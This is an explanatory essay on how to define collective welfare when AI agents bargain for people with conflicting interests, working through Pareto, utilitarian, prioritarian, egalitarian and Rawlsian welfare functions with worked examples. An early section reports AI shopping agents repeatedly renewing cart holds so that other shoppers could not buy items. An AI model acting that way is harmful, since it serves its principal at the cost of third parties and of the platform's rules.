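# How to define collective welfare when AI agents act for people whose interests conflict

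## Why a market of AI agents needs a definition of collective welfare

Collective welfare is a measure of how well things go for a group of people taken together. Economists and philosophers have argued over its definition since Jeremy Bentham's day, mostly with government choices in mind, such as which tax or division of land leaves a population better off. The same question now arises in markets where software buys and sells. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that searches, bargains or pays on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. A market in which AI agents find partners, bargain or trade for their principals is called an agent-mediated market.

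*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) uses the shorter name "agentic markets" and gives ChatGPT's agent mode and Amazon's assistant Rufus as early examples on the consumer's side. Firms are automating their side too, so a buyer's agent may question a seller's agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) extends the idea to matching markets, where people must choose each other and price alone does not determine who is matched with whom.

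These markets are still small. Meta released its Muse agents in September 2026, and within weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, mostly to shop, according to Meta's chief executive (Yildirim, 2026, *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*). But from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, the payment company Stripe recorded only about $20 million in orders from AI agents, compared with $40 billion in payments of every kind over the same days a year earlier (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Distrust may partly explain the low spending, since 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

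### Two agents and one room

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe two travellers whose AI agents try to book the same accommodation for the same date. One traveller cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The agents can bid against each other, or one can give way in return for virtual currency and spend it on another request that matters more to the person it represents.

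An engineer can judge how well an agent serves its own principal from the principal's side alone, by checking whether it found the room, kept to the budget and followed its instructions. Whether the result is good for both travellers, the hotel and anyone else who wanted the room is a separate problem that better agents do not solve. Even if both agents were perfect, one traveller would still have to sleep elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues make this point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on their users' preferences and values. They write that aligning one agent in isolation stops being realistic once that agent meets others acting for other users.

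A case from October 2026 shows that AI agents can serve their principals well while harming other people. The RealReal, a platform for secondhand luxury goods, lets a shopper hold an item for 20 minutes by placing it in a cart. Reporters from The Verge had Muse agents renew the hold for hours, so that no other shopper could buy the item. The agents did excellent work for their principals but harmed other stakeholders (a stakeholder is anyone whose interests a deal affects, whether or not they have an AI agent), including shoppers who had never used an AI agent. The company responded by making it harder for agents to log in, fill carts and check out, Yildirim reports. That response also harms some people, including those whose agents had behaved decently.

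An AI agent can help the person who sent it while leaving consumers as a group worse off, even if nobody exploits a loophole. In a mathematical model by Lucier and colleagues, shoppers arrive one after another and learn from the record left by earlier shoppers. For example, an agent hiring a caterer can help its user by asking about allergies and free dates before booking. But if the platform records only that a caterer failed somebody's checks, and not which check, later shoppers may write off a caterer who would have suited them. Consumers as a group can then end up worse off than if the agents had searched less thoroughly. The model doesn't show this harm when search becomes easier but no more thorough, so the warning is narrow. Still, it shows that improving each transaction doesn't necessarily improve the market.

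Nor does the existing technical plumbing resolve the conflict over the room. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, surveys the open standards that AI agents use to trade: the Model Context Protocol connects them to outside tools and data, x402 handles payment, and ERC-8004 covers identity and reputation. For the question of who gets a resource when many agents want the same one, Aldridge's entry is "Not yet answered". (Aldridge is affiliated with AbleBlox, a company that develops one of the market designs in the survey.)

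When several travellers' agents want the same room, a queue, an auction and a lottery could each give it to a different traveller, so a platform owner who picks one of these methods takes a position on whose interests should give way. Researchers also take a position when they score an experiment. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market, compares total consumer welfare with the highest total the market could reach, and so counts only consumers. That choice may be sensible, but it needs a defence, because a market can raise the total while moving value from one group to another. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) complain in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that public debate has focused on how much value AI will add and paid far less attention to how people will divide it.

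### Utility, welfare functions and Pareto improvement

Welfare means how well things go for one person. A utility is a number that stands for that welfare or for the person's preferences. The two can differ: a traveller may prefer the room above the bar and sleep badly in it. Endriss (2006), in *Social Choice and Welfare*, a lecture for computer scientists, defines a utility function as a mapping from possible agreements to numbers, with a higher number for an agreement the party likes better, and warns that human beings do not typically reason in such numbers. (Endriss uses "agent" for the party whose utility counts. In an agent-mediated market that party is the principal, and the software has no utility of its own in the calculation.)

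An outcome can be represented as a row of numbers, (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), giving each person's utility. A welfare function is a rule that turns such rows into one ranking of outcomes, often by giving each row a single score, such as the sum of its entries or the smallest entry. Endriss notes that computer scientists who study systems of many agents often treat the sum as the most important notion of social welfare, and that the appropriate notion depends on the application.

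We might not need any of these functions if we could rely on Pareto improvements, which are less contentious. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. In symbols, the move from row u to row v is a Pareto improvement if vᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every person i and vᵢ > uᵢ for at least one. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available change would be a Pareto improvement on it. The idea is attractive because we only need to compare each person's welfare before and after the change. This requires no interpersonal comparison, meaning no judgement that one person is better off than another or gains more.

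A welfare function has to rank every pair of outcomes, but the Pareto test cannot rank two outcomes when interests conflict, because moving from either one to the other makes someone worse off. Letting the travellers pay each other does not solve this. Suppose that one traveller's agent already holds the room, that this traveller would sell it for anything above 20 units of currency, and that the other would pay up to 80. Both are better off with a sale at 30 or at 70 than with no sale. But raising the price from 30 to 70 hurts the buyer, and lowering it from 70 to 30 hurts the seller. The Pareto test therefore ranks a sale at either price above no sale, but it cannot rank the two prices against each other, and the price is what the two agents are bargaining about.

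Without payments, the Pareto criterion can fail to rank any of the possible outcomes. Aldridge describes a market with three products and three users, each of whom receives one product. All three users rank the products in the same order, so each of the six possible assignments leaves someone with the weakest. That person's utility is between 12.54 and 18.27 units below the average value they place on the three products. No move from one assignment to another is a Pareto improvement, because any user who gets a better product displaces someone who gets a worse one. But the users' total utility ranges from 133.52 to 149.52, and the assignments with the highest and lowest totals give the weakest product to different people.

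### Three ways to divide a week's computing time

An invented example shows exactly how welfare functions disagree. A platform has one week of scarce computing time, a resource that Tomašev and colleagues list among those that users' agents may have to share. Three users, Ana, Ben and Chen, have each sent an AI agent to ask for as much of it as possible. The platform can choose from three schedules. Under A, Ana's job runs first, Ben's next, and Chen's in whatever hours remain. Under C, the platform shifts hours to Chen until all three users fare equally well, which takes many hours because Chen gains little from each one. Schedule B falls between A and C.

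The table gives each person's welfare under each schedule and scores each schedule in three ways. For now, we assume that the platform knows the welfare numbers and that they are comparable, so Chen's life at 40 is going exactly as well as Ana's at 40.

| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Chen | Sum | Minimum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 64 | 4 | **168** | 4 | 20 |
| B | 64 | 49 | 36 | 149 | 36 | **21** |
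| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | **40** | 18.97 |

No schedule is a Pareto improvement on another. If the platform moves from A to B, Ana loses 36 and Ben loses 15, while Chen gains 32. If it then moves from B to C, Ana loses another 24 and Ben another 9, while Chen gains another 4. Chen loses if either move is reversed. A platform that applies only the Pareto test therefore has no reason to choose one schedule over the others.

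A vote would select A by two to one, but it would ignore how much each person stands to gain or lose. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem also limits what any rule can do with people's rankings alone. Rules that use the welfare numbers can do more. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare and ranks A first. Moving from B to A lowers Chen's welfare by 32 but raises Ana's and Ben's by a total of 51. The simplest egalitarian function takes the minimum, which is the welfare of the worst-off person. It ranks C first, because the worst-off person there has 40.

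The sum of square roots is one example of a prioritarian function, a sum in which a gain of a given size counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The square root does this because its curve flattens as welfare rises. An increase from 4 to 36 raises Chen's root from 2 to 6, while a larger increase, from 64 to 100, raises Ana's root only from 8 to 10. The move from A to B therefore adds 4 for Chen and subtracts 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, which lifts the score from 20 to 21. The move from B to C adds about 0.3 for Chen and subtracts about 2.4 for the other two combined. Other curves could be used instead of the square root. One close enough to a straight line would favour A, and one that bends sharply enough would favour C.

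So the three functions rank different schedules first, given the same facts. Neither more data about the week's computing jobs nor more capable agents would reconcile them. Tomašev and colleagues observe that different notions of fairness lead to different sets of preferred outcomes. They cite a measure called the "price of fairness", the welfare a group gives up by choosing a fair distribution over the one with the most welfare. By that measure, B gives up 19 and C gives up 48. The measure is useful to a platform owner who wants to know what a choice gives up, but it takes the highest total as the benchmark. An egalitarian could equally compute a "price of efficiency": under schedule A, the worst-off person gets 36 less than they could have had.

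### Welfarism

All three functions take the row of welfare numbers as their only input. This assumes welfarism, the view that the ranking of outcomes depends only on people's welfare. If two outcomes have the same numbers for the same people, a welfarist ranks them equal, however they came about.

Some people reject the view that only welfare matters. Imagine two weeks that both end at (100, 64, 4). In one, Ana's agent waited its turn. In the other, it blocked the schedule with repeated holds, as the Muse agents did at The RealReal. Many people would call the second week worse, and would also think it mattered if Ana had paid for the machines or if Chen had broken a promise. W. D. Ross held that happiness in proportion to merit has a value beyond that of the happiness itself. A welfarist can reply that blocking does harm welfare in the longer run, because other users will send blocking agents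 of their own and machines will stand idle during the holds. The welfarist would then count more consequences and more people instead of adding a separate value. This reply is strong for most real markets, where bad conduct tends to spread, but it does not answer a critic who thinks blocking is wrong even when it has no further consequences.

Welfarists disagree about the three schedules because they answer three questions differently. Does a unit of welfare count the same whoever receives it, so that 51 for Ana and Ben outweighs 32 for Chen? If not, is that because Chen has less than the others, or because Chen has little, regardless of what the others have? Can a gain of 4 to the worst-off person justify a loss of 33 to everyone else?

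Dropping the table's assumptions raises other questions. Someone has to decide what makes Ana's 100 and Chen's 4 comparable, and whether the amount of money each would pay could be used instead. Schedule A might seem less harsh if a lottery had decided who would be in Chen's position, or if the three users took turns in it each week. Chen's agent may know little about Chen or have reason to exaggerate. The table also omits a fourth user who sent no agent. Finally, someone must decide which function the platform applies, or whether it should apply one at all, since some people object to every such function.

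## The utilitarian view: add up everyone's welfare

A utilitarian would choose schedule A simply because its total of 168 is the highest. Utilitarians argue that equal gains count equally, so a gain of 10 matters as much if it goes to Ana as if it goes to Chen. If so, the platform can compare two schedules by adding up what some users gain and subtracting what others lose. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that having equal concern for people just means giving equal weight to their interests. This equality applies to each unit of welfare, so people may still end up with very unequal amounts.

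The classical utilitarian function is the unweighted sum:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

A weighted sum first multiplies each person's welfare by a fixed positive number:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The weights can change which schedule is chosen. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1, schedule B scores higher than A once Chen's weight exceeds 51/32 (about 1.6), and C scores higher than B once that weight exceeds 33/4 (8.25). So an argument for using a weighted sum doesn't favor any of the three schedules unless it also specifies the weights.

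Early utilitarians said little about why people's welfare should be added up rather than combined in some other way. Bentham told readers to "sum up the numbers" for everyone an act affects, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify this choice. The economist John Harsanyi offered a justification in two papers published in 1953 and 1955.

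### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The 1955 paper contains what economists now call the aggregation theorem. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Most real schedules are lotteries in this sense, because a job may crash or overrun. The theorem also refers to a social observer, who is whoever ranks the options on the group's behalf. Here that is the platform. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the premises, which in their core version are:

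1. Each person's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility theory.
2. The social observer's preferences over lotteries follow it too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. A person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third option into two lotteries does not change which is better. If lottery A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of them is worse. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that, for anyone who satisfies these axioms, we can assign each outcome a utility number so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility, weighted by probability.

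The numbers come from the gambles a person would accept. Ana's best slot on the machines is assigned a utility of 1, and no slot a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between an afternoon slot and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best slot and a 30% chance of no slot, the afternoon slot has a utility of 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

The three premises imply that the observer ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Under these premises, some weights could be zero or negative. They must all be positive if we also assume that the observer prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference.

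Why a sum? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof about dividing fruit that works equally well for computing time. Suppose the platform could give Ana the afternoon slot, worth 0.7 to her, and give Ben a morning slot, worth 0.5 to him. Consider two ways of tossing a coin:

- Together: on heads both get their slots, and on tails neither gets anything.
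- Apart: on heads only Ana gets her slot, and on tails only Ben gets his.

Ana has a 50% chance of her slot in both cases, and so does Ben of his. Each of them is therefore indifferent between the two lotteries, and by premise 3 the platform must be indifferent as well. By premise 2, the platform's average utility must then be the same in both:

½ W(both) + ½ W(neither) = ½ W(Ana only) + ½ W(Ben only)

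If we set W(neither) at 0 and double each side, we get W(both) = W(Ana only) + W(Ben only), which is already a sum. It remains to connect each term to the person's own utility. Ana regards her slot as exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best one. Ben gets nothing either way, so the platform must agree with her. W(Ana only) is therefore 0.7 times the value the platform puts on Ana alone having the best slot, and that value is her weight. The same reasoning gives Ben's term as 0.5 times his weight. For larger groups, we repeat the steps. (The proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur alongside any outcome for Ben. Proofs without this assumption exist, but they need harder mathematics and may not fix a single set of weights.)

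Egalitarians will object to premise 3. In the "together" coin toss, either both users get a slot or neither does, while in "apart" one always gets a slot and the other gets nothing. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer "together", but premise 3 rules that preference out. Others reject premise 2, including Peter Diamond, who argued that society may care about giving people a fair chance.

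Rejecting a premise, however, can lead a platform to choose an option that every user likes less than another. Suppose the platform will assign places in the schedule by drawing names from a hat, and the numbers in our table are the utilities of those places. Before the draw, each user has an average utility of 56 under A, 49.7 under B and 40 under C, so all three want A. A platform that scored final outcomes by the sum of the square roots of utilities would still pick B, and one that scored them by the minimum utility would pick C.

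A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies this argument to AI. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that does what humanity would want on reflection.) The post concludes that an AI acting for many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, since any other consistent rule could lead it to an option that everyone likes less. One commenter replied that people don't have to accept a theorem's conclusion if they dislike it, and that the right response is to ask them which premise they reject. That seems correct, and the hat example shows why someone might reject the unanimity premise. It is persuasive when users face the same draw, but in the original example Chen knows from the start who will be last, and the three users agree on nothing.

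The theorem also requires people to agree about the odds. Suppose Ana's agent thinks a machine is 90% reliable and Ben's thinks it is 60% reliable. The platform has to use one probability, but no single probability reproduces a positively weighted sum of both users' expected utilities across all options. Mongin and Pivato show that, for two people who value outcomes differently but agree on at least one comparison, the theorem's premises can all hold only if both people assign the same probabilities. A commenter on the forum post suggests that an AI with better estimates than anyone else could consider what people would want if they knew those estimates. This restores the theorem, but the AI would be acting on corrected versions of people's wishes and might overrule a preference that they all actually have.

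### A chooser who could be anyone

Harsanyi's earlier argument starts from impartiality. Imagine someone who must choose a schedule while knowing only that they have an equal chance of becoming Ana, Ben or Chen, complete with that person's tastes. Self-interest can't bias the choice, because the chooser doesn't know whose interests are theirs. If the chooser follows expected utility theory and, when imagining being Ana, ranks options as Ana does, they will maximise the average:

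W = (1/n)(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)

In a fixed group, the average and the sum rank outcomes in the same order. If we again read the table's numbers as utilities, the averages are still 56, 49.7 and 40, so the chooser picks A. The equal odds make the weights equal, which the aggregation theorem did not do.

The philosopher John Rawls accepted a similar thought experiment but rejected its use of probabilities, and concluded that the chooser should protect the worst-off position. Mongin and Pivato review other difficulties. A chooser who sets aside all their own preferences may no longer be anyone in particular, and it is unclear how fully one person can take on another's outlook (their example is Alice imagining herself as Cleopatra or Shakespeare). The chooser also needs some attitude to risk, and people differ in theirs. A cautious chooser who values welfare by its square root would average 6.7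 under A, 7 under B and 6.3 under C, and would pick B.

### Do the utilities measure welfare?

The cautious chooser illustrates the best-known objection to Harsanyi, which the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark developed. Utilitarianism is about welfare, but utility in Harsanyi's theorem describes how people choose between lotteries, and nothing in the premises implies that utility and welfare are the same.

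Suppose, for example, that the table's numbers measure welfare and that all three users are cautious about risks to their welfare, so that each user's utility is the square root of their welfare. Adding up these utilities with equal weights is the same calculation as the prioritarian function in the table's last column, so the platform satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and still chooses B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude more generally that the theorem yields utilitarianism if utility rises in a straight line with welfare, and prioritarianism if each extra unit of welfare adds less utility than the one before.

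In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), Weymark describes Harsanyi's results as derivations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. Weymark adds that if U is always positive and ranks a person's lotteries correctly, U³ ranks them correctly too. We prefer U because it lets us calculate a lottery's value as an average, but that convenience doesn't show that U measures how well a life is going. If we used U³ instead, the social function would no longer be a plain sum.

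One reply is that people ought to be neutral about risks to their own welfare, which would make the line straight. On this view, a 50–50 gamble between doubling your welfare and losing all of it is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. That is hard to believe, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk acknowledge. They support neutrality indirectly, arguing that the theorem and impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality stands out among the possible attitudes because it is symmetric. But symmetry is a weak reason to conclude that a cautious person is mistaken to be cautious.

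In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) present a proof as a reply to Sen, not as a foundation for utilitarianism. They begin with a classical utilitarian who adds up welfare numbers whose meaning doesn't depend on gambling. They then assume that this person's ranking of outcomes that are certain can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. It follows that the welfare numbers must be expected-utility numbers, and that every other observer who accepts the premises must use a weighted sum of them. The proof shows that a utilitarian can consistently claim Harsanyi's theorem. It won't persuade an opponent who thinks people are rightly cautious about their welfare, because that opponent will deny that any such extension exists.

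Greaves instead questions whether welfare had an exact scale to begin with. Suppose someone says that one cubic box is "twice as big" as another. This could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another without meaning anything definite by "twice as much better". If so, Harsanyi chose one reasonable way to make a vague word precise, rather than confusing utility with welfare.

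Greaves's reply is the best of the three, though it makes utilitarianism a less striking claim, because adding welfare is then right partly because of how Harsanyi defined the welfare scale. His theorem supports adding a platform's numbers if they come from the risks that users would accept, once someone has fixed the weights. It gives no reason to add satisfaction ratings or hours saved rather than, say, their square roots.

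### Separate persons

Even if the numbers measure welfare, some critics think it is wrong to add them across people. We accept an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Rawls argued in 1971 that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, and wrote that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." The person who sits through the dentist's appointment gets the benefit later, but Chen gets nothing back for losing 32 so that Ana and Ben can gain 51. Robert Nozick made the same complaint about using a person for others' benefit, writing that "his is the only life he has".

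Chappell and Meissner answer that everyone who stands to gain also has only one life. Ana and Ben could each make the same objection to Chen, and a rule against uncompensated losses would give everyone a veto, which few people want. Quoting Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, they note that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help those in need accepts that it is sometimes right to impose a cost on one person for another's benefit. Rawls's own theory also requires sacrifices from the wealthy.

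Another version of the complaint is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers for welfare. Chappell and Meissner imagine someone who has enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people and is as indifferent about whom to save as about choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They agree that this indifference is a moral mistake but deny that utilitarians have to make it. A utilitarian can value each person's welfare separately, weigh one against the other, and still regret the loss for the sake of the person who bears it. This is a good answer about attitudes, but it doesn't change which schedule the platform chooses.

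The most difficult cases set many small gains against one large loss. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, a worker named Jones is trapped in severe pain in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match for many viewers. With enough viewers, the sum favours letting the match continue. Most people find that intolerable, however large the audience. Utilitarians reply that we have poor intuitions about very large numbers, and that refusing to add small gains has worse results. Derek Parfit supports the second point with the example of a community of just over a million people. For each member in turn, we can either give that member one more year of life or give everyone else one more minute. Choosing the minute every time gives everyone about a million minutes, or about two years, while choosing the year every time gives everyone only one year.

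So a policy of always favouring the one large benefit would leave the whole community worse off. But this happens because everyone collects a million of the small gains. In a single choice, the person who misses out on the year never gets it back. Chappell and Meissner reply that each choice has the same value whether or not we repeat it, so a single choice must be worth the average of the repeated ones. Critics who care whether gains and losses balance within one person's life will reject that step. Parfit's argument is therefore a strong defence of adding when the same people win some decisions and lose others, but a weak one when a scheduler puts Chen last every week.

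### The utility monster and diminishing returns

Nozick also imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. To maximise total welfare, we would have to give the monster everything.

Utilitarians traditionally reply that real people aren't like this, because each extra unit of a good adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. A thousand dollars matters more to someone poor than to someone rich. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, a history by a critic of the argument, reports that Francis Edgeworth and A. C. Pigou used this premise to defend progressive income tax, on the grounds that moving money from rich to poor raises total welfare, other things being equal. Utilitarianism is therefore often egalitarian about money, even though it is indifferent to how welfare is distributed.

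Diminishing returns lead to equal shares only if people benefit equally from the same resources. Suppose Ana and Chen divide 100 hours of computing time, and each one's welfare depends on the square root of their hours. If they benefit equally, the sum is highest when each has 50. If any given number of hours instead gives Ana three times as much welfare as it gives Chen, the sum is highest when Ana has 90 hours and Chen has 10, which makes Ana nine times as well off as Chen. Modest differences in how well people use a resource can therefore make the total favour a very unequal division, even without a utility monster. Chen's low score under schedule A arises in the same way.

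A commenter on the forum post proposes multiplying the monster's utility by a small number so that it no longer dominates. This is compatible with the aggregation theorem, which leaves the weights open. If the monster's large numbers reflect an arbitrary choice of units, the adjustment corrects a measurement error. But if the monster really gains that much, a smaller weight violates the utilitarian principle that equal gains count equally. A consistent utilitarian would instead accept that the monster's welfare dominates and say that our intuitions are unreliable about a being whose experience we cannot imagine. How large a concession this is depends on whether anything like the monster will ever use the platform.

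### Computing the sum and sharing out the work

To apply the view, the platform solves an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be the hours that person i receives and T the total available:

maximise a₁u₁(x₁) + … + aₙuₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ T and every xᵢ ≥ 0

If the numbers are comparable, a classical utilitarian sets every weight to 1. If they aren't, a common method is to rescale each person's utility so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, which Mongin and Pivato call relative utilitarianism. On our three schedules this gives totals of 2 for A, about 1.66 for B and 1 for C, so A still comes first. But rescaling gives a user who barely cares which schedule wins as much influence as one whose livelihood depends on it. A platform could also use the same formula but give paying subscribers larger weights, in which case equal gains would no longer count equally.

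Sums are convenient because the platform can judge a change by looking only at the people it affects. If a swap of hours raises Ana's welfare by 5 and lowers Ben's by 3, it raises the unweighted total by 2, regardless of how Chen or a million other users are faring. Economists call this property separability, and prioritarian sums have it too. Harsanyi used it in a separate argument for adding that involves no probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that this argument also leaves open how the numbers being added relate to welfare.

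Finding the best way to match people to single items is also manageable. Twenty users can be paired with twenty rooms in about 2.4 quintillion ways, but standard algorithms find the pairing with the highest total welfare without checking them all. The problem becomes much harder when users want bundles, such as a room and a flight on the same date.

The platform can also leave much of the calculation to the users' agents, so it never needs to see anyone's full welfare function. When returns diminish smoothly, the total is highest when one more hour would add the same weighted amount of welfare for everyone who receives any time. To find this point, the platform announces a threshold and asks each agent how many hours its principal can use before another hour would add less weighted welfare than the threshold. In the example with Ana and Chen, a threshold of 0.2 draws requests for about 56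 hours and 6 hours, which leaves time unused. The platform then lowers the threshold, and at about 0.158 the requests are 90 and 10.

This procedure works only if the agents treat the price as a real cost. Charging money gives them a reason to, but the market then maximises surplus (buyers' willingness to pay minus sellers' costs), which is only a stand-in for total welfare. Some auctions are designed so that an agent does best for its principal by bidding truthfully. By a general theorem in economics, competitive markets can also reach any Pareto optimal outcome, given the right starting distribution. This includes the outcome with the highest weighted sum, which is always Pareto optimal. Mongin and Pivato point out that the theorem assumes traders are certain of what they are trading and agree about it.

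### What a utilitarian would say to Chen

Schedule A leaves Chen with a welfare of 4 while Ana has 100. A utilitarian can tell Chen that the platform gave the 32 units Chen would have gained under B the same weight as everyone else's welfare. Ana and Ben would have lost a total of 51 units under B, and they could fairly have asked why their losses mattered less than Chen's gain. The utilitarian can add that Chen's loss is still regrettable.

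They should also look for something better than A. If Ana could pay Chen an amount that lowered her welfare by 10 units and raised Chen's by 20, the total would rise to 178 and Chen would have 24. A payment could plausibly have this effect if Chen is poor, and a utilitarian has good reason to arrange it. There is also a practical reason to do so. Another commenter on the forum post observes that people who expect an AI to leave them worse off have an incentive to shut it down. Chen can't do that, but can leave the platform if leaving offers more than 4 units. The platform should include the effects of that departure in its total.

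If no payment is possible and Chen has no better alternative, the utilitarian has no further remedy. Chen may object that a welfare of 4 is miserable. A utilitarian will treat this as a reason to check whether an extra hour would really help Chen so little, since people who have little usually benefit most from a little more. But if the numbers are right, Chen's low welfare gives Chen no additional claim, and the next hour should go to Ana if she would gain even slightly more from it.

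## The egalitarian view: reduce inequality or raise the worst-off

An egalitarian would not give Ana the next hour just because she would gain slightly more from it than Chen. Under schedule A, Ana already has 100 and Chen has 4. Some egalitarians object to the gap itself. Others object only that Chen has so little when another schedule would leave nobody below 36. People often treat these objections as one view because both count against A, but they lead to different formulas and can favour different schedules.

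### Inequality as bad in itself

Almost anyone can oppose inequality for its effects, for example because it gives rich people power over poor people. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that equality also has value apart from anything else it promotes. On this view, it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own.

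Wanting less inequality is different from wanting badly-off people to do better. Temkin compares a situation where some people are at level 20 and others at 10 with one where some are at 2,000 and others at 1,000. Everyone is far better off in the second situation, but Temkin counts its inequality as worse because the gap has grown from 10 to 1,000. An egalitarian can still prefer the second situation overall, because equality need not be the only ideal or the most important one.

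Because of the phrase "no fault or choice", a platform that accepted Temkin's view would have to know why Chen is behind, and the welfare numbers don't contain that information. Chen gains little from each hour of computing time, perhaps because the job is unavoidably heavy or because Chen refuses to replace wasteful software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes a similar worry that equalising welfare would give more resources to people with a taste for oysters and fine wine than to people who are content with less.

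To turn the view into a formula, we need a measure of inequality. The best known is the Gini index, which economists usually apply to income or wealth but which works for welfare too. It is the average gap between two people's welfare, divided by twice the mean:

G = (sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n² × mean)

Under schedule A the three gaps are 36, 60 and 96. They add up to 192, or 384 when we count each pair in both directions, as the formula does. Dividing 384 by 2 × 9 × 56 gives 0.381, where 0 would mean perfect equality.

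The index says nothing about how well off people are, so economists combine it with the mean to get the Gini welfare function:

W = mean × (1 − G)

For three people, this is 5/9 of the lowest welfare level plus 3/9 of the middle one plus 1/9 of the highest. Under A, a unit for Chen counts five times as much as a unit for Ana because Chen ranks last and Ana ranks first. The weights depend only on rank, so they would be the same if Chen had 4,000 and Ana had 100,000.

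### Maximin and leximin

Someone who cares about Chen's low position, and not about the gap, can score schedules by their minimum, as we did earlier. Economists call this rule maximin:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

The two functions disagree about our schedules:

| Schedule | Mean | Gini index | Gini welfare | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100, 64, 4) | 56 | 0.381 | 34.7 | 4 |
| B (64, 49, 36) | 49.7 | 0.125 | **43.4** | 36 |
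| C (40, 40, 40) | 40 | 0 | 40 | **40** |

Gini welfare ranks B first because B's higher mean outweighs its modest inequality. Maximin ranks C first because C's worst-off person fares best, not because C is the most equal schedule. Maximin would rank a schedule worth (100,000, 41, 41) above C.

Even supporters of maximin want to fix how it handles ties. Suppose the platform can choose between (40, 40, 40) and (40, 60, 90). The lowest number is 40 in both, so maximin ranks them equal, although the second gives Ben 20 more and Chen 50 more and leaves Ana no worse off. Leximin breaks such ties by listing the welfare levels in each outcome from lowest to highest and comparing the lists entry by entry. At the first difference, the outcome with the higher entry ranks higher. Here the lowest entries are equal and the next are 40 and 60, so leximin ranks (40, 60, 90) higher. Unlike maximin, leximin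 ranks every Pareto improvement above the outcome it improves on.

Some egalitarians would object to this repair. In *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, Gibson (2021) reports an argument by the philosopher G. A. Cohen about the choice between (5, 8) and (5, 10). If inequality is unfair to the people at the bottom unless they gain from it, the extra 2 units are unjustified. But the extra units need no justification if anything that helps some people and hurts nobody is acceptable. Leximin is based on the second principle, so it ranks (5, 10) higher. A reader who dislikes that ranking probably cares about inequality itself.

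### What Rawls proposed

Rawls's proposal is narrower than maximin, although economists often call maximin "Rawlsian". In *A Theory of Justice*, a revision of his 1971 book, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or aims in life. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties, and then fair equality of opportunity. Only within those limits would they apply the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. High pay for surgeons could pass this test if too few people would otherwise do the job and the poorest benefit from having surgeons.

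The principle applies to the "basic structure" of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. Rawls warns that it may not suit private associations or the making of contracts, and he says it is a mistake to require every transaction, taken in isolation, to be just. Our week of computing time is close to a case he sets aside, in which someone divides a given stock of goods among known individuals who did not produce it together. There, Rawls says, it is natural to share the goods according to desires and needs, or even to maximise total satisfaction. So a platform owner who picks schedule C for that one week can't cite Rawls as authority for that choice.

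Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana (2022), in *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law*, challenge the long-standing assumption that Rawls's principles don't apply to private law at all. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, disagrees with them about personal injuries but agrees that the difference principle covers property and contracts for economic purposes, and wrongs such as fraud and price fixing. On either account, the principle could help a legislature decide which contracts AI agents may make, but it would not determine the price two agents should settle on.

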